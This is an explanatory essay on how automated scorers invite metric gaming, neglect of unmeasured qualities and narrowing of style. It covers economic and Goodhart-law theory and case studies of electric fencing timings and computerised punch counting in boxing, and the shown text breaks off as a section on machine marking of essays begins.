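# Metric gaming and narrowing of style under automated judges

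## How a scoring machine can change what is performed

In taekwondo, sensors in the body protector score kicks to the trunk. A light kick that just reaches the required force scores as much as a hard one.

The sensor is an automated judge, or scorer, which is a device or program that turns a performance into a score partly or entirely without human judgement. Other examples are the electric apparatus in fencing, programs that mark essays, cameras that track a gymnast's joints, and software that assesses job applicants. Reward models, which are trained on human preferences, are also automated judges, and developers use their scores to train other AI systems. All these judges score a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the quality people care about. Essay length can be a proxy for good writing, and force on a sensor can be a proxy for an effective kick. Many devices also have a scoring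 threshold, the minimum force, duration or angle needed for a point.

Organisers turn to scoring machines because human judging has faults. Judges may favour compatriots or famous names, or take bribes when their mark decides a medal. Even honest judges often give the same routine different marks, and a tired examiner may mark the last essay of the day more harshly than the first. Human judges are also expensive, which matters little at a single final but a great deal to an examination board with hundreds of thousands of scripts. A machine applies one rule to every performance at low cost and cannot be bribed, though its designers can build their own biases into it. Because the rule is consistent, performers can find out by trial and error what earns points and practise exactly that, which is harder with a panel whose members disagree. Performers also tailor their work to human judges, so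 the difference is one of degree.

### Gaming, neglect and narrowing

Three different things can go wrong when performers train for a score, and each can happen without the others.

Metric gaming means raising a score without raising the quality it should measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, give the example of a teacher who alters students' test results. The results go up, but the students know no more than before. The teaching stays as varied as it was, since no subject was dropped to raise the results.

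Neglect of the unmeasured means moving effort away from qualities that earn no score. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, describe production workers on piece rates who take poor care of the machines they share. If inspectors check the output, the count accurately reflects the extra parts but omits the damage to the machines.

Narrowing of style is a fall in the variety of techniques or styles, within one performer's work or across many performers. After Dick Fosbury won the 1968 Olympic high jump title by going over the bar backwards, nearly every leading jumper adopted his technique, and style in the event narrowed. The jumpers were not gaming the measure, because they really did clear the height and the event has no other goal they could have neglected.

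The light kick may involve all three. It can score without troubling the opponent, it gives competitors a reason to spend less time developing power, and if it replaces other kicks, the sport becomes less varied. Each of these effects needs its own evidence.

### The multitask model

Neglect has the most developed theory, which comes from the economics of pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted to explain why employers often pay a fixed wage even when they could measure and reward output. They cited a dispute at the time over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop fostering curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written expression so they could drill the basic skills on the test. Older models could not represent the opponents' argument because in them a worker has one task and chooses only how hard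 to work at it.

An example much simpler than the paper's model shows the mechanism. A performer divides 10 hours between a measured quality (m hours) and a second quality (u hours). The audience values the result at √m + √u, so both qualities matter equally and the first hours spent on either add the most value. The score is √m + w√u, where w is the second quality's weight, between 0 and 1.

One more hour on the measured quality adds about 1/(2√m) to the score, and one more hour on the second adds about w/(2√u). A performer who wants the highest score shifts hours from one to the other until the two gains are equal. That gives √u = w√m, so u = w²m. Since the hours must add up to 10, m = 10/(1 + w²).

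| Weight w | Hours on m | Hours on u | Measured part, √m | Value to the audience, √m + √u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 0.25 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 3.07 | 3.83 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

As the weight falls from 1 to 0, the measured part improves by 41 per cent and the value to the audience drops by 29 per cent. An official who looked only at the measured part would report steady progress. The performer really is better at m, so this is not gaming. At w = 0.5, the performer spends only 2 hours on the second quality, yet the audience loses just about 5 per cent of the value. Even w = 0.25 prevents roughly half of the full loss.

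That comforting result depends on how the two qualities combine. If the audience valued √m × √u, so that a performance with none of the second quality were worthless, the same splits of time would give 5 at full weight, 4 at half weight and 0 at zero weight. Holmstrom and Milgrom make a similar assumption in their example of a home-remodelling contractor. Timely completion is measurable, but courtesy and attention to detail are not, and a job done with no effort on these unmeasured qualities is worthless to the homeowner. They prove that the best contract of the type they study then pays a fixed sum with no bonus for finishing on time, even if the contractor does not mind risk. The proof also assumes that people will willingly do some work without a bonus.

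Their general model replaces the fixed 10 hours with a cost of effort, and adds measurement error and a worker who dislikes risk. For a teacher whose work on basic skills (task 1) is measurable and whose work on higher-order thinking (task 2) is not, the best bonus rate on the test is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task. The C terms describe the curvature of the teacher's cost of effort. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task grows more tiring, and C₁₂ is positive when work on one task makes the other more tiring. r is the teacher's dislike of risk, and σ² is the error variance of the test. The numerator is the benefit of extra basic-skills teaching minus the benefit of the higher-order teaching it displaces. When the second term is larger, the formula gives a negative bonus, even if the test becomes more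 accurate. When the two tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the case for a bonus is stronger.

A contest cannot adopt the fixed wage, because it exists to rank people. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should put easily measured tasks into one job, with strong incentives, and hard-to-measure tasks into another. A contest could do something similar by awarding separate prizes for separate qualities.

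### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Two older and looser statements dominate discussion of the subject, and both came from outside sport. In 1971 the British monetary authorities adopted a new approach to managing the money supply. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, described operating it as troublesome in a 1975 paper, *Problems of Monetary Management* (reprinted as Goodhart, 1984).

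*Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account of how the law came about, is posted on an anonymous central-banking blog and appears to be an encyclopedia entry by Goodhart himself. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had until then been most stably related to national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, especially those for the measures the banks had picked. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any stable pattern found in past figures "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The account describes the remark as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation, and Goodhart used nearly the same words to an interviewer in Radix UK's *Big data*. The version most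 people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a 1997 rewording by Marilyn Strathern, an anthropologist writing about audit in British universities.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached his law through evaluating government programmes. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974. According to this law, the more officials rely on a quantitative indicator for decisions, the more pressure people will put on it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". This distortion of social processes goes beyond Goodhart's remark, which concerned only the loss of a useful statistical relationship.

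In one of Campbell's examples, private contractors in Texarkana whose pay depended on pupils' test gains gamed the final test by teaching the answers to specific items. In another, staff at an employment office who were rated by the number of people they placed in work concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected those who most needed help. Campbell also described Soviet factories that narrowed their output to a single product to avoid retooling when their target was monetary value, and made their heaviest items when it was weight. He conceded that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. He also thought achievement tests might be good indicators under ordinary teaching, and lost their value only once the scores became the goal.

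### Ways for a proxy to fail

Neither law explains why the link between measure and goal breaks. Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional failure can occur without any misbehaviour. A score is quality plus some error, so selecting the highest scores also selects for lucky errors. If quality and error are both normally distributed around zero with the same spread, a performer who scores 10 has an expected quality of 5. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone. It describes this kind of failure as the easiest of the four to beat, since a statistician can discount high scores in advance. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. Both are right in a sense, because discounting corrects the estimate but the coach still can't tell which of the tall players are bad at basketball.

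Extremal failure occurs when selection pushes performances outside the range in which anyone checked the proxy. Longer essays may be better among those that students ordinarily write, but that may not hold for an essay three times the usual length. A measuring instrument can fail in the same way, as a wind gauge does in winds stronger than it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* treats this kind of failure as harder to foresee, because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

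Causal failure happens when an intervention changes how the measure relates to the goal. Suppose students who do well on one test tend to do well on another, partly because some are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains the whole class in test-taking, students will no longer differ in that skill, and the two sets of scores will probably agree less than before. The crudest intervention of this kind is to alter the marks directly.

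In the adversarial case, other people respond to the measure in pursuit of their own aims. The usual example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras, though Manheim and Garrabrant do not vouch for the story. A competitor who trains to score well on a sensor is another example. The regressional and extremal kinds, by contrast, can arise from selection alone. A national federation that picks its team by sensor scores may end up with a team that fights differently from earlier ones, even though no athlete has changed how they fight.

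The harm from over-optimising a measure depends on the size of its rare large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. Long tails, in which very large gaps are rare but not negligibly so, make harm more likely. An essay-marking program that is slightly wrong about every essay is therefore less dangerous than one that marks nearly all essays correctly but gives a few odd ones far too high a mark, because optimising for the score favours essays like those few.

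### When a scoring rule can reward real effort

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when a better scoring formula can solve these problems. They first argue that not all effort aimed at a score is gaming, citing Daniel Koretz, a scholar of educational testing, who sorted test preparation into seven kinds. Advocates of high-stakes tests hope for three of these, in which teachers work harder, teach more or work more effectively. The other four are reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating. Reallocation is close to what multitask theory predicts.

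In their model, a person divides a limited budget of effort among several actions. The evaluator cannot see the actions, only features that the actions raise, such as a test mark and a homework mark. The evaluator may use any rule under which raising a feature never worsens the person's outcome. In their main example, a student can study, which raises both marks, or can cheat on the test or copy the homework from the internet.

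Suppose that an hour of cheating adds 3 units to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 units to the homework, and an hour of study adds 2 units to each. Dishonesty raises either mark faster than study does, so a student graded on the test alone does best by cheating. But replacing one hour of study takes forty minutes of cheating and another forty of copying, so study is the faster way to raise both marks. The teacher can make study the student's best choice by balancing the two weights. If marks rise in direct proportion to the units, any weight on the test between one third and two thirds of the grade will work.

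If cheating and copying instead contribute 5 units an hour, the student can replace an hour of study with 48 minutes of them and spend the other 12 minutes raising both marks further, so no weighting of the marks can make study worthwhile.

Kleinberg and Raghavan turn this exchange rate into a general test. The test calculates the least total effort, on any mix of actions, that would match one unit of effort on the desired action on every feature. This figure can't exceed 1, because the mix can be the desired action itself. If it is below 1, no permitted rule will induce a person to choose the action. If it equals 1, some rule will induce the person to put all their effort into the action, and a plain weighted sum of the features is enough. If any permitted rule induces a given division of effort among several actions, a weighted sum can induce it too. The budget and the rate at which returns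 diminish affect which weights work, but not whether any do.

Where a weighted sum of features fails to encourage real effort, a more elaborate formula on the same features will fail too. The scorer's designer has to add a feature that real effort raises and gaming does not, or make gaming take more effort. The ten-hour example at w = 0 is the extreme case. Hours spent on the second quality raise no feature, so a performer gets the same feature values by skipping them, and no formula on those features can give the performer a reason to spend them.

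The theorem assumes that performers know the rule and respond to it perfectly, and that the evaluator knows how much each action contributes to each feature. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes part of this by allowing for people who do not fully understand the rule. It also covers pass-or-fail decisions, where people invest enough to pass with reasonably high probability instead of always striving for more. A sensor with a scoring threshold makes this kind of decision at every kick. Kleinberg and Raghavan do not regard keeping the rule secret as a robust defence, because people can infer the rule from its decisions and insiders will know it before outsiders do.

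### Measuring variety

None of these models measures narrowing, but Shannon entropy can. Claude Shannon introduced it in 1948 in his theory of communication. If technique i makes up a share pᵢ of all the techniques performed, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. It is zero when everyone uses the same technique and highest when all the techniques are equally common. Simply counting the techniques in use is a poor guide, because a technique that appears once in a season counts as much as one that appears in every bout.

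Entropy is hard for a sports fan or an examiner to interpret, so it helps to convert it into an effective number of styles, e^H, which is the number of equally used styles that would give the same entropy. Four techniques used equally give H = ln 4 = 1.39 and an effective number of 4.0. If one technique rises to 70 per cent and the others fall to 10 per cent each, H is 0.94 and the effective number falls to about 2.6, even though all four techniques are still in use.

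A study that reports an effective number of techniques has to state whether the figure describes individual competitors or the whole field. If four competitors each use a single, different technique, the effective number is 1.0 for each competitor and 4.0 for the field. If all four then learn to use the four techniques equally, each competitor's number rises to 4.0 and the field's stays at 4.0, but the competitors can no longer be told apart by technique. The number also depends on how finely the researchers divide techniques, and small samples tend to understate it because they miss rare techniques.

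### What would count as evidence

When technique changes after a scoring machine is introduced, it can be hard to show that the machine caused the change. Studies usually compare performances from before and after the machine's introduction. The comparison is more convincing when it covers many earlier seasons, because they can show whether the change had already begun. A comparison group also helps, such as a league that kept its human judges over the same years. Even then, the line between before and after may be unclear, because competitors can start to adapt as soon as a federation announces a new machine.

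A better design compares two scorers under the same rules. If both score the same bouts, researchers can see where they disagree, and so where performers could game the scoring, but not whether anyone has done so. To find out whether performers change what they do, researchers need the same people to compete under each scorer, knowing which is in use and preferably assigned to it at random.

The third kind of evidence comes from a held-out judge, which researchers keep out of training so they can check whether a gain in score is real. An outside evaluator played much the same role in Texarkana and discovered the teaching of test answers. If the held-out judge's marks rise along with the score, the improvement is probably real. If they stay flat, gaming is the likely reason, and if they fall, performers may have given up something that the held-out judge rewards and the scorer does not. This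 check works only if the two judges have different flaws. A second essay-marking program that also favours length will also give padded essays higher marks. A held-out judge that marks one performance at a time will also miss narrowing, because every performance can improve while all of them become more alike.

The same pattern can appear even if the machine has not changed how anyone performs. A federation that introduces a sensor may change the points for a head kick or the length of a round in the same season, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects. Stronger opposition can also make athletes drop showier techniques, since a slow spinning kick that works against a weak opponent may be reckless against a good one. The new scores may change who gets selected without changing how any individual performs, so a study that follows the same performers is more informative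 than one that compares whole fields.

When performers converge on one style under a scoring machine, the hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that the style simply works better. Fosbury's technique took over high jumping with no change in how officials measured a jump. Convergence after a scoring machine is introduced is therefore weak evidence that the machine caused it. The evidence is stronger if the technique that spread scores well on the machine but poorly with a held-out judge, or if it spreads only where the machine is in use.

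## Electric fencing and punch counting in boxing, 1930s to 2016

Fencing judges used to decide by eye whether a hit had landed. The tip of a foil is small and fast, and the fencers' bodies often hide it, so judges could be sure of a hit only if the tip stayed on the target for a moment. Atlas Obscura's *The Long History Behind Fencers’ Hit-Detecting Electrified Gear* traces the electrical alternative to 1896, when a British newspaper reported that a fencer called Mr Little had developed a foil that completed a circuit and rang a bell. The governing bodies formally adopted an apparatus, the Laurent-Pagan, almost forty years later.

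Épée was the first of fencing's three weapons to be scored electrically because its rules are the simplest. The whole body is a target, so the machine only had to detect that the tip had struck the opponent. *The Impact of Modifying Scoring Equipment on Foil Attack Point*, a study by 沈 (Shen) from a Taiwanese sports college, dates the first use in épée to 1931, and the apparatus reached the Olympics in 1936. Foil followed in 1949, by Shen's account, and at the Olympics in 1956. Only hits on the torso count in foil, so foilists wear a conductive jacket, the lamé, which lets the machine distinguish valid hits from hits elsewhere. Sabre fencers can also score with the edge of the blade, and sabre was not scored electrically until the late 1980s, or at the Olympics until 1992.

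Fencers adapted to electric scoring. According to British Fencing, the national federation, speed became most important in épée once the weapon was electric. When human judges scored sabre, fencers used to aim where the judges could see or hear the blow, such as the mask, which rang, and they cut hard at the arm for the same reason. Shen writes that electric scoring made lighter touches worthwhile and left fencers with fewer welts.

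### How an electric foil registers a hit

The tip of an electric foil is a spring-loaded button that breaks a circuit when pressed. To score, a fencer must press the tip against the target with a force equal to the weight of at least 500 grams and keep the circuit broken for a minimum period, called the contact time or impact time. A coloured light comes on if the tip lands on the lamé, and a white light comes on, with no point awarded, if it lands on an arm, a leg or the mask.

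A second setting, the blocking time, limits how long after the first hit the machine will register a hit from the other fencer. When both coloured lights are on, the referee applies right of way, the convention that gives the point to the fencer who began the attack, or to the opponent if they deflected the blade (a parry) and then hit back (a riposte). The foil apparatus therefore automates only part of the judging, determining whether each tip landed and whether the two hits were close enough in time to compare.

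Both settings are scoring thresholds, and fencers learned to exploit both.

### Why the flick paid

In a flick, the fencer swings the blade back, whips it forward, and stops the hand abruptly so that the blade bends and the tip curls over towards the target. Michaelsen and Cleland (2019), in *Kinematic determinants of scoring success in the fencing flick*, compare the motion to a fly-fishing cast. The bent blade goes around the opponent's parry and reaches the shoulder, flank and back, which a straight lunge almost never reaches.

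A bent blade springs straight again, so the tip leaves the target very quickly. Alberto Bernacchi, an Italian fencing master who wrote about the timings for other fencers, gives the old contact time as 1 to 5 milliseconds. That was short enough for a flick to score, and for hits to register without a thrust. The side of the tip could drag along the rough metallic cloth of the lamé, and the friction broke the circuit.

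The old blocking time of about 750 milliseconds also helped attackers score with the flick. An attacker could advance with the arm bent and the blade pulled back, watch how the defender reacted, and choose a target late. If the defender hit first with a counterattack, the attacker still had that long to land the flick, and could win the point on right of way if the attack had been continuous.

Whether this was metric gaming depends on what a foil hit is meant to represent. If it represents a thrust that would have wounded someone with a stiff, sharp sword, then the flick, a touch made by whipping the blade, raised scores without improving the fencing. Fencers who liked the flick saw it as a difficult skill that added to the available attacks and targets, so in their view the short contact time made foil more varied.

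The flick appears to predate electric scoring, since an account of an early electric scorer in *The Lancet* in the 1890s lists among its advantages that "flicks, or blows, or grazes produce no result". The technique became widespread only in the 1980s, roughly three decades after foil went electric. A permissive threshold made it an effective way to score, but fencers still had to develop the technique and learn to land it reliably.

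### The trials of 2003

The international fencing federation, FIE (2003), appointed a special commission to test new settings, and its members took part in trials with foil and sabre fencers. They connected each pair of fencers to two machines. One had the existing settings, with a contact time of just over 1 millisecond and a blocking time of 700 to 800 milliseconds, and technicians could adjust the other on the spot. Referees scored from the adjustable machine alone and compared the two sets of lights afterwards. Because both machines received the same hits, any disagreement between them came from the settings and not from a change in how anyone fenced.

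The commission first measured exchanges on competition video and found minimum blocking times of 165 milliseconds for foil and 100 for sabre. These left no margin for applying right of way properly. The trials therefore started at 350 and 200 milliseconds and went down until referees could no longer describe the action, then back up until every action in the rules could register, with some room to spare. The commission settled on 200 milliseconds for foil and 120 for sabre.

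The commission found the contact time in a similar way. At about 15 milliseconds, roughly 60 to 70 per cent of badly executed hits no longer registered. The report does not state how many hits this percentage is based on, or give a figure for correct thrusts lost at the same setting. The commission also wanted other measures to support the longer contact time: blades with no more than 1 centimetre of curve, a tip that needed 750 grams to trigger instead of 500, and a limit on the angle of the grip.

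The commission recommended trying the new settings for a season in the junior World Cup. Shen recounts that the FIE's congress agreed in November 2003, and that in August 2004 the federation extended the settings to all its recognised competitions for 2004–05, including senior foil. Fencing.net's *Best Effort, Bad Result?* attributes the extension to the difficulty of maintaining two sets of machines.

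| Foil setting | Before | Commission's proposal | In force from 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact time | 1–5 ms | 14–16 ms | 13–15 ms |
| Blocking time | 700–800 ms | 195–205 ms | 275–325 ms |

The ranges in the last column are Bernacchi's. Michaelsen and Cleland give 15 milliseconds as the minimum contact time, so the exact tolerance is uncertain by a millisecond or two. The heavier tip seems to have been dropped. Walter Flaschka's article *Future foil*, written before the change took effect, included 750 grams among the measures the congress had approved, but the foils in Michaelsen and Cleland's study still needed only 500.

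### What the new timings did to foil

Shen tested the change on seven foilists from the National Taiwan College of Physical Education, four men and three women, most of them near the top of the national rankings. In one test he wired a 2004 machine and a 2005 machine together and collected ten hits of each type that lit the older one. The newer machine registered these:

| Type of hit | Lit the 2004 machine | Also lit the 2005 machine |
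|---|---|---|
| Flick to the back | 10 | 3 |
| Flick from the side | 10 | 7 |
| Sudden hit while retreating | 10 | 5 |
| Thrust that slides as the opponent twists away | 10 | 5 |
| Slightly late simultaneous attack | 10 | 3 |
| Hit at close quarters | 10 | 5 |

The new settings removed seven of the ten flicks to the back, as the FIE intended, but only three of the ten side flicks. They also removed seven of the ten slightly late simultaneous attacks, half of the sliding thrusts, and half of the hits by retreating fencers, who tend to pull the hand back at once. With only ten hits of each type, the ranking of the techniques is less certain than it looks in the table. If the hits were independent, the true survival rate of the back flick could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

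The blocking time had a clearer effect. In free bouts, where Shen did not allow flicks, both lights came on 13 times with the 2004 settings and 5 times with the new ones. The attackers' share of single lights hardly changed, at 23 of 40 with the 2004 settings and 24 of 40 with the new ones. Fewer double lights meant fewer decisions about right of way, which was another of the federation's aims.

In a separate test of the side flick, defenders were free to hit into the attack. They scored 18 single-light hits with the 2004 settings and 30 with the 2005 settings, while the number of flicks that produced no light rose from 11 to 30. Some of the flicks that produced no light missed the target. The defenders also knew which attack was coming, so they could hit into it more easily than in a real bout. Shen predicted that fencers would abandon the back flick, keep using the flick to the chest and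 shoulder, and retreat more often instead of parrying.

Reports from the first season partly support him. After the first top-division event in the United States, *Best Effort, Bad Result?* described flicks to the back as much harder, while flicks to the chest and front shoulder still landed. Fencers had shifted the flick from attacks to ripostes. Attacks into preparation, in which a defender strikes an opponent who is advancing but has not yet launched the final attack, were becoming more common again because the attacker could no longer answer with a quick flick to the back. Flaschka reviewed film of the 2005 Paris tournament in *Video Review* and counted one scoring flick in the men's team final, along with straight ripostes of a kind he said had been rare for years. He also saw fencers who hesitated to attack and bouts in which the clock ran out.

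The federation had wanted traditional bladework, but its shorter blocking time did not help the riposte as everyone had hoped. Under right of way, a riposte, the hit that follows a parry, beats a remise, in which the opponent continues the original attack. With a blocking time of 300 milliseconds, the remise can land first and lock out a slow riposte, so the referee has no second hit to compare. Bernacchi observed fewer parries and ripostes and more counterattacks, since fencers would rather hit into an attack than parry and risk the lockout.

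#### Correct thrusts that did not score

The loudest complaints were about straight hits. A fast thrust bends the blade sharply, and the tip can bounce off or twist away before reaching the new 15-millisecond threshold. Hard chest protectors made the bounce worse. Some fencers wore the plastic guard between the jacket and the lamé, which worked well enough that officials at a junior World Cup stepped in between rounds to ban it. The threshold also gave defenders a new way to game the scoring. A defender could rush onto a straight lunge, and the sudden loss of distance would bend the attacker's blade too quickly for the hit to register, while the defender's own hit still did.

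At the Seoul World Cup that season, the foilists in the semi-finals and final protested in front of the FIE's president, René Roch, by fencing each bout to a single touch. Fencing.net's *Protests in Seoul* reports that all three bouts ended 1–0. Three of the four semi-finalists were German. One of them, Ralf Bissdorf, had represented the athletes on the FIE's commission. The German federation had recently written to Roch that the contact time was too long and that "high numbers of correct thrusts are not registered". It added that the short blocking time restricted the range of actions and made foil less attractive, and it blamed these problems on too little testing under real conditions.

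The German letter made two charges, and the evidence for the first is stronger. Shen's results and the Italian federation's tests support the first, that the machine missed good hits. The second, of a smaller repertoire, concerns narrowing of style and rests on the judgement of people who knew the sport well. Bernacchi likewise argued that without the flick, an attacker has fewer places to aim because the back and shoulders are nearly out of reach. Nobody in this dispute measured the effective number of techniques before and after the threshold changed. The lenient threshold had encouraged a technique that many fencers thought improper. If the critics were right, the strict threshold meant to remedy this narrowed style by removing options.

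Italy asked for a compromise threshold of 8 to 10 milliseconds, which its federation hoped would register more correct thrusts. But a contact-time threshold sorts hits only by duration, and some flicks last longer than some thrusts, so any setting accepts some flicks or rejects some thrusts. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Separating flicks from thrusts of the same duration would require a second measurement, such as the direction of the tip on arrival.

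The compromise does not seem to have prevailed. The required contact time was still 15 milliseconds when Michaelsen and Cleland filmed two skilled teenage foilists flicking at a small target that imitated the top of an opponent's shoulder. One scored on 58 per cent of 211 attempts and the other on 45 per cent of 172. Keeping a consistent distance from the target mattered for both. The results show that trained fencers can keep the tip in place for long enough. However, the dummy did not move or parry, and the study did not include the old settings, so it cannot show how many of these flicks the change had made worthless.

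Coaches noticed the same thing earlier. Allen Evans conceded in Coaches Compendium, a few years after the change, that very advanced fencers could return to flicks, but said these no longer worked well against opponents who closed in and twisted away. Bernacchi thought that flicks had practically vanished from women's foil and that few men could still do them. He also saw more "pumping", in which a fencer pulls the forearm back before the hit, hoping for longer contact but often getting a harder bounce.

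The longer contact time made the flick take more effort, which is one of the remedies available to a designer in Kleinberg and Raghavan's analysis. The flick had been useful to many fencers but became useful mainly to experts, and much of the burden fell on ordinary club fencers, who had less time to retrain. The shorter blocking time was less successful by the federation's own standard. Evans thought that the attempt to restore conventional fencing had instead favored counterattackers and fencers who persist with a remise.

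### Judges with buttons

At the 1988 Olympics in Seoul, judges gave a boxing gold medal to South Korea's Park Si-Hun after Roy Jones Jr. of the United States had thoroughly outboxed him. The International Boxing Association (AIBA) responded with a computerised punch count, first used at the Olympics in Barcelona in 1992. Five judges at ringside each pressed a button when they saw a boxer land a scoring punch. According to Raja's *Introduction of New AIBA Scoring System*, written when he was secretary general of the Indian federation, a point counted only if three of the five judges pressed within one second.

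Judges scored every punch without sensors in the gloves or vests, and the computer counted a punch only when enough of them agreed. This rule was attractive after Seoul because one bribed judge could not add a point alone. Raja conceded that the scoring could still be manipulated.

The rules gave equal value to any clean blow with the knuckle part of the glove, whether it landed on the front or sides of the head or on the body above the belt. In practice, head and body punches were not counted equally because some punches are easier to see, and requiring three judges to register a punch magnifies the difference. If each judge independently has the same chance p of spotting a punch and pressing in time, the chance that at least three of the five do so is 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

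| Chance that one judge registers the punch | Chance that the punch scores |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99% |
| 80% | 94% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 40% | 32% |
| 20% | 6% |

If each judge registers 80 per cent of clean head punches and 40 per cent of clean body punches, a clean head punch is three times as likely to score as a clean body punch, though each judge is only twice as likely to register it. These percentages are invented, and real judges are not independent, because two who sit near each other miss the same punches. The direction of the effect is still clear, and it gave boxers good reason to aim at the head and to throw straight punches that everyone around the ring could see.

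The one-second window made combinations hard to score. When a boxer landed three quick punches, a judge had to see each one and press three times, and at least two other judges had to press within the same second for each punch to count. One judge might still be pressing for the first punch while another responded to the third. Raja estimated that a combination of three clean punches would probably have earned one point. A boxer who threw a single jab and stepped away could earn the same, with less effort and less risk of a counter.

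Under the rule, a boxer could even win when all five judges' own tallies favoured the opponent, and Raja reports bouts in which this happened. Suppose Red lands ten body punches, and a different pair of judges sees each one. Five judges form ten pairs, and each judge belongs to four of them, so every judge credits Red with four punches. Blue lands three jabs that all five see. Each judge has Red ahead by 4 to 3, but none of Red's punches gets the three presses needed to count, so the machine records a 3–0 win for Blue.

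AIBA removed this anomaly in March 2011 by abolishing the one-second window. Each judge now kept a separate count. For each boxer in each round, the computer averaged the three closest counts. If several sets of three were equally close, it dropped the highest and lowest counts and averaged the rest, so a boxer with counts of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 received 6. A judge who saw three punches in a combination could press three times and have all three count. Raja told Indian boxers and coaches to change their training accordingly, because others might continue for some years with "the old style of single straight punches".

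The new way of calculating scores still depended on judges seeing body punches and pressing their buttons fast enough. In 2013 AIBA stopped counting punches and adopted professional boxing's system, in which judges award the winner of a round 10 points and the loser usually 9 or 8.

### What boxers did under the counter

Charles Butler, chairman of AIBA's medical commission, argued for abolishing punch counting in the Inquirer's *Olympic boxing drops head guards, changes scoring*. He said boxers punched the head because they knew a body shot would earn nothing, and that an opponent's head snapping back was the surest sign that a punch would count. He thought this was dangerous, and that the old system had also been unfair to counterpunchers.

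An Associated Press report from the Rio Games, published by Sports Illustrated as *With a new scoring system, boxing ready for an Olympic fight*, described harmless jabs outscoring combinations and body shots under punch counting, and frequent holding in the heavier classes. Critics called the result "fencing with gloves", and taekwondo drew the same comparison when it introduced sensors. The closest to an individual case is the American heavyweight Cam F. Awesome, who had built his style on landing light scoring blows and avoiding punches. He narrowly failed to qualify for Rio once power and combinations became more useful. His teammate Mikaela Mayer thought that punches win fights under any system.

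These accounts fit all three effects. Choosing light jabs because judges could see them is metric gaming, and the lack of body punches shows neglect of the unmeasured, even though the rule book nominally rewarded them. If most boxers came to rely on single straight punches, style narrowed too. But the evidence is all testimony, much of it from officials defending a new policy. Butler spoke for the federation that was dropping the counter, and Tom Virgets, who told the Associated Press that boxing had become fencing, sat on its executive committee. Awesome, who lamented the change, is a more persuasive witness because his account of his own success is unflattering.

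Counts of body punches and combinations by the same boxers under both scoring systems would be stronger evidence. However, in 2013, the same year the scoring changed, AIBA removed head guards for elite men, which could have changed how willing they were to trade punches to the head. Women kept their head guards, so a shift towards body punching among women after 2013 would be harder to attribute to the head guard rule.

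Virgets also said that AIBA trained its judges inconsistently and then evaluated them ruthlessly, until they worried more about keeping their positions than about judging well. Raja lists a computerised evaluation of judges among the features that the 2011 reform abolished. If that evaluation compared each judge with the majority, it was safer to press the button for punches that everyone would see and not to score doubtful body shots. The judges would then have been adapting to a score of their own, with the same consequence for the boxers.

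### The return of discretion

The Rio report's optimism was premature. It quoted Virgets, who cited close wins by boxers from Kenya and Namibia as proof that a boxer's country no longer mattered. As the tournament went on, disputed decisions grew into a judging scandal, and AIBA sent some referees and judges home. Boxing had gone back to relying on judges' overall impressions and faced the kind of dispute the punch counter was meant to prevent.

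This is the best argument for the punch counter, and it is partly convincing. Under the ten-point system, a judge makes one overall decision per round, and a dishonest or incompetent judge is hard to catch because almost any decision in a close round can be defended. With the counter, each button press refers to a particular punch, which others can check on film. Still, the Rio Olympics do not show that the counter had kept boxing honest. Judges had the final say both before and after the federation changed its scoring, and the Indian official who welcomed the 2011 reform thought the previous version was open to manipulation too.

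By 2022 the federation, now called the IBA, was considering computer scoring again. A proposal to its board, IBA (2022), argued that the ten-point system had been designed for longer professional bouts, that judges found its full range hard to use, and that a new method should "eliminate the ability to manipulate the round or the bout". Judges would score each minute of a three-minute round separately, giving one point to the better boxer or two for total dominance. They would enter the scores electronically, perhaps with a clicker or a handheld paddle that vibrated at the end of each minute.

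Under this proposal, judges would still have weighed the quality of the blows along with technical and tactical superiority, rather than return to counting individual punches, but they would have scored nine times in a bout instead of three. Shorter scoring periods leave a judge less to remember and make it harder for a flurry in the last thirty seconds to decide a whole round, although they might also encourage boxers to throw a flurry at the end of every minute. The proposal called for a pilot study and listed the impact on boxers among the "current unknowns".

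## Machine marking of essays and spoken English, 1966 to 2026

Machine marking of essays began with Ellis Page, who had taught high-school English in the United States. One assignment could mean 150 papers, and he remembered spending long weekends marking them. In *Project Essay Grade*, his later account of the marking program he built, Page recalls that the College Board, which was marking hundreds of thousands of essays by hand each year, paid for his first experiments. He published the results in 1966.

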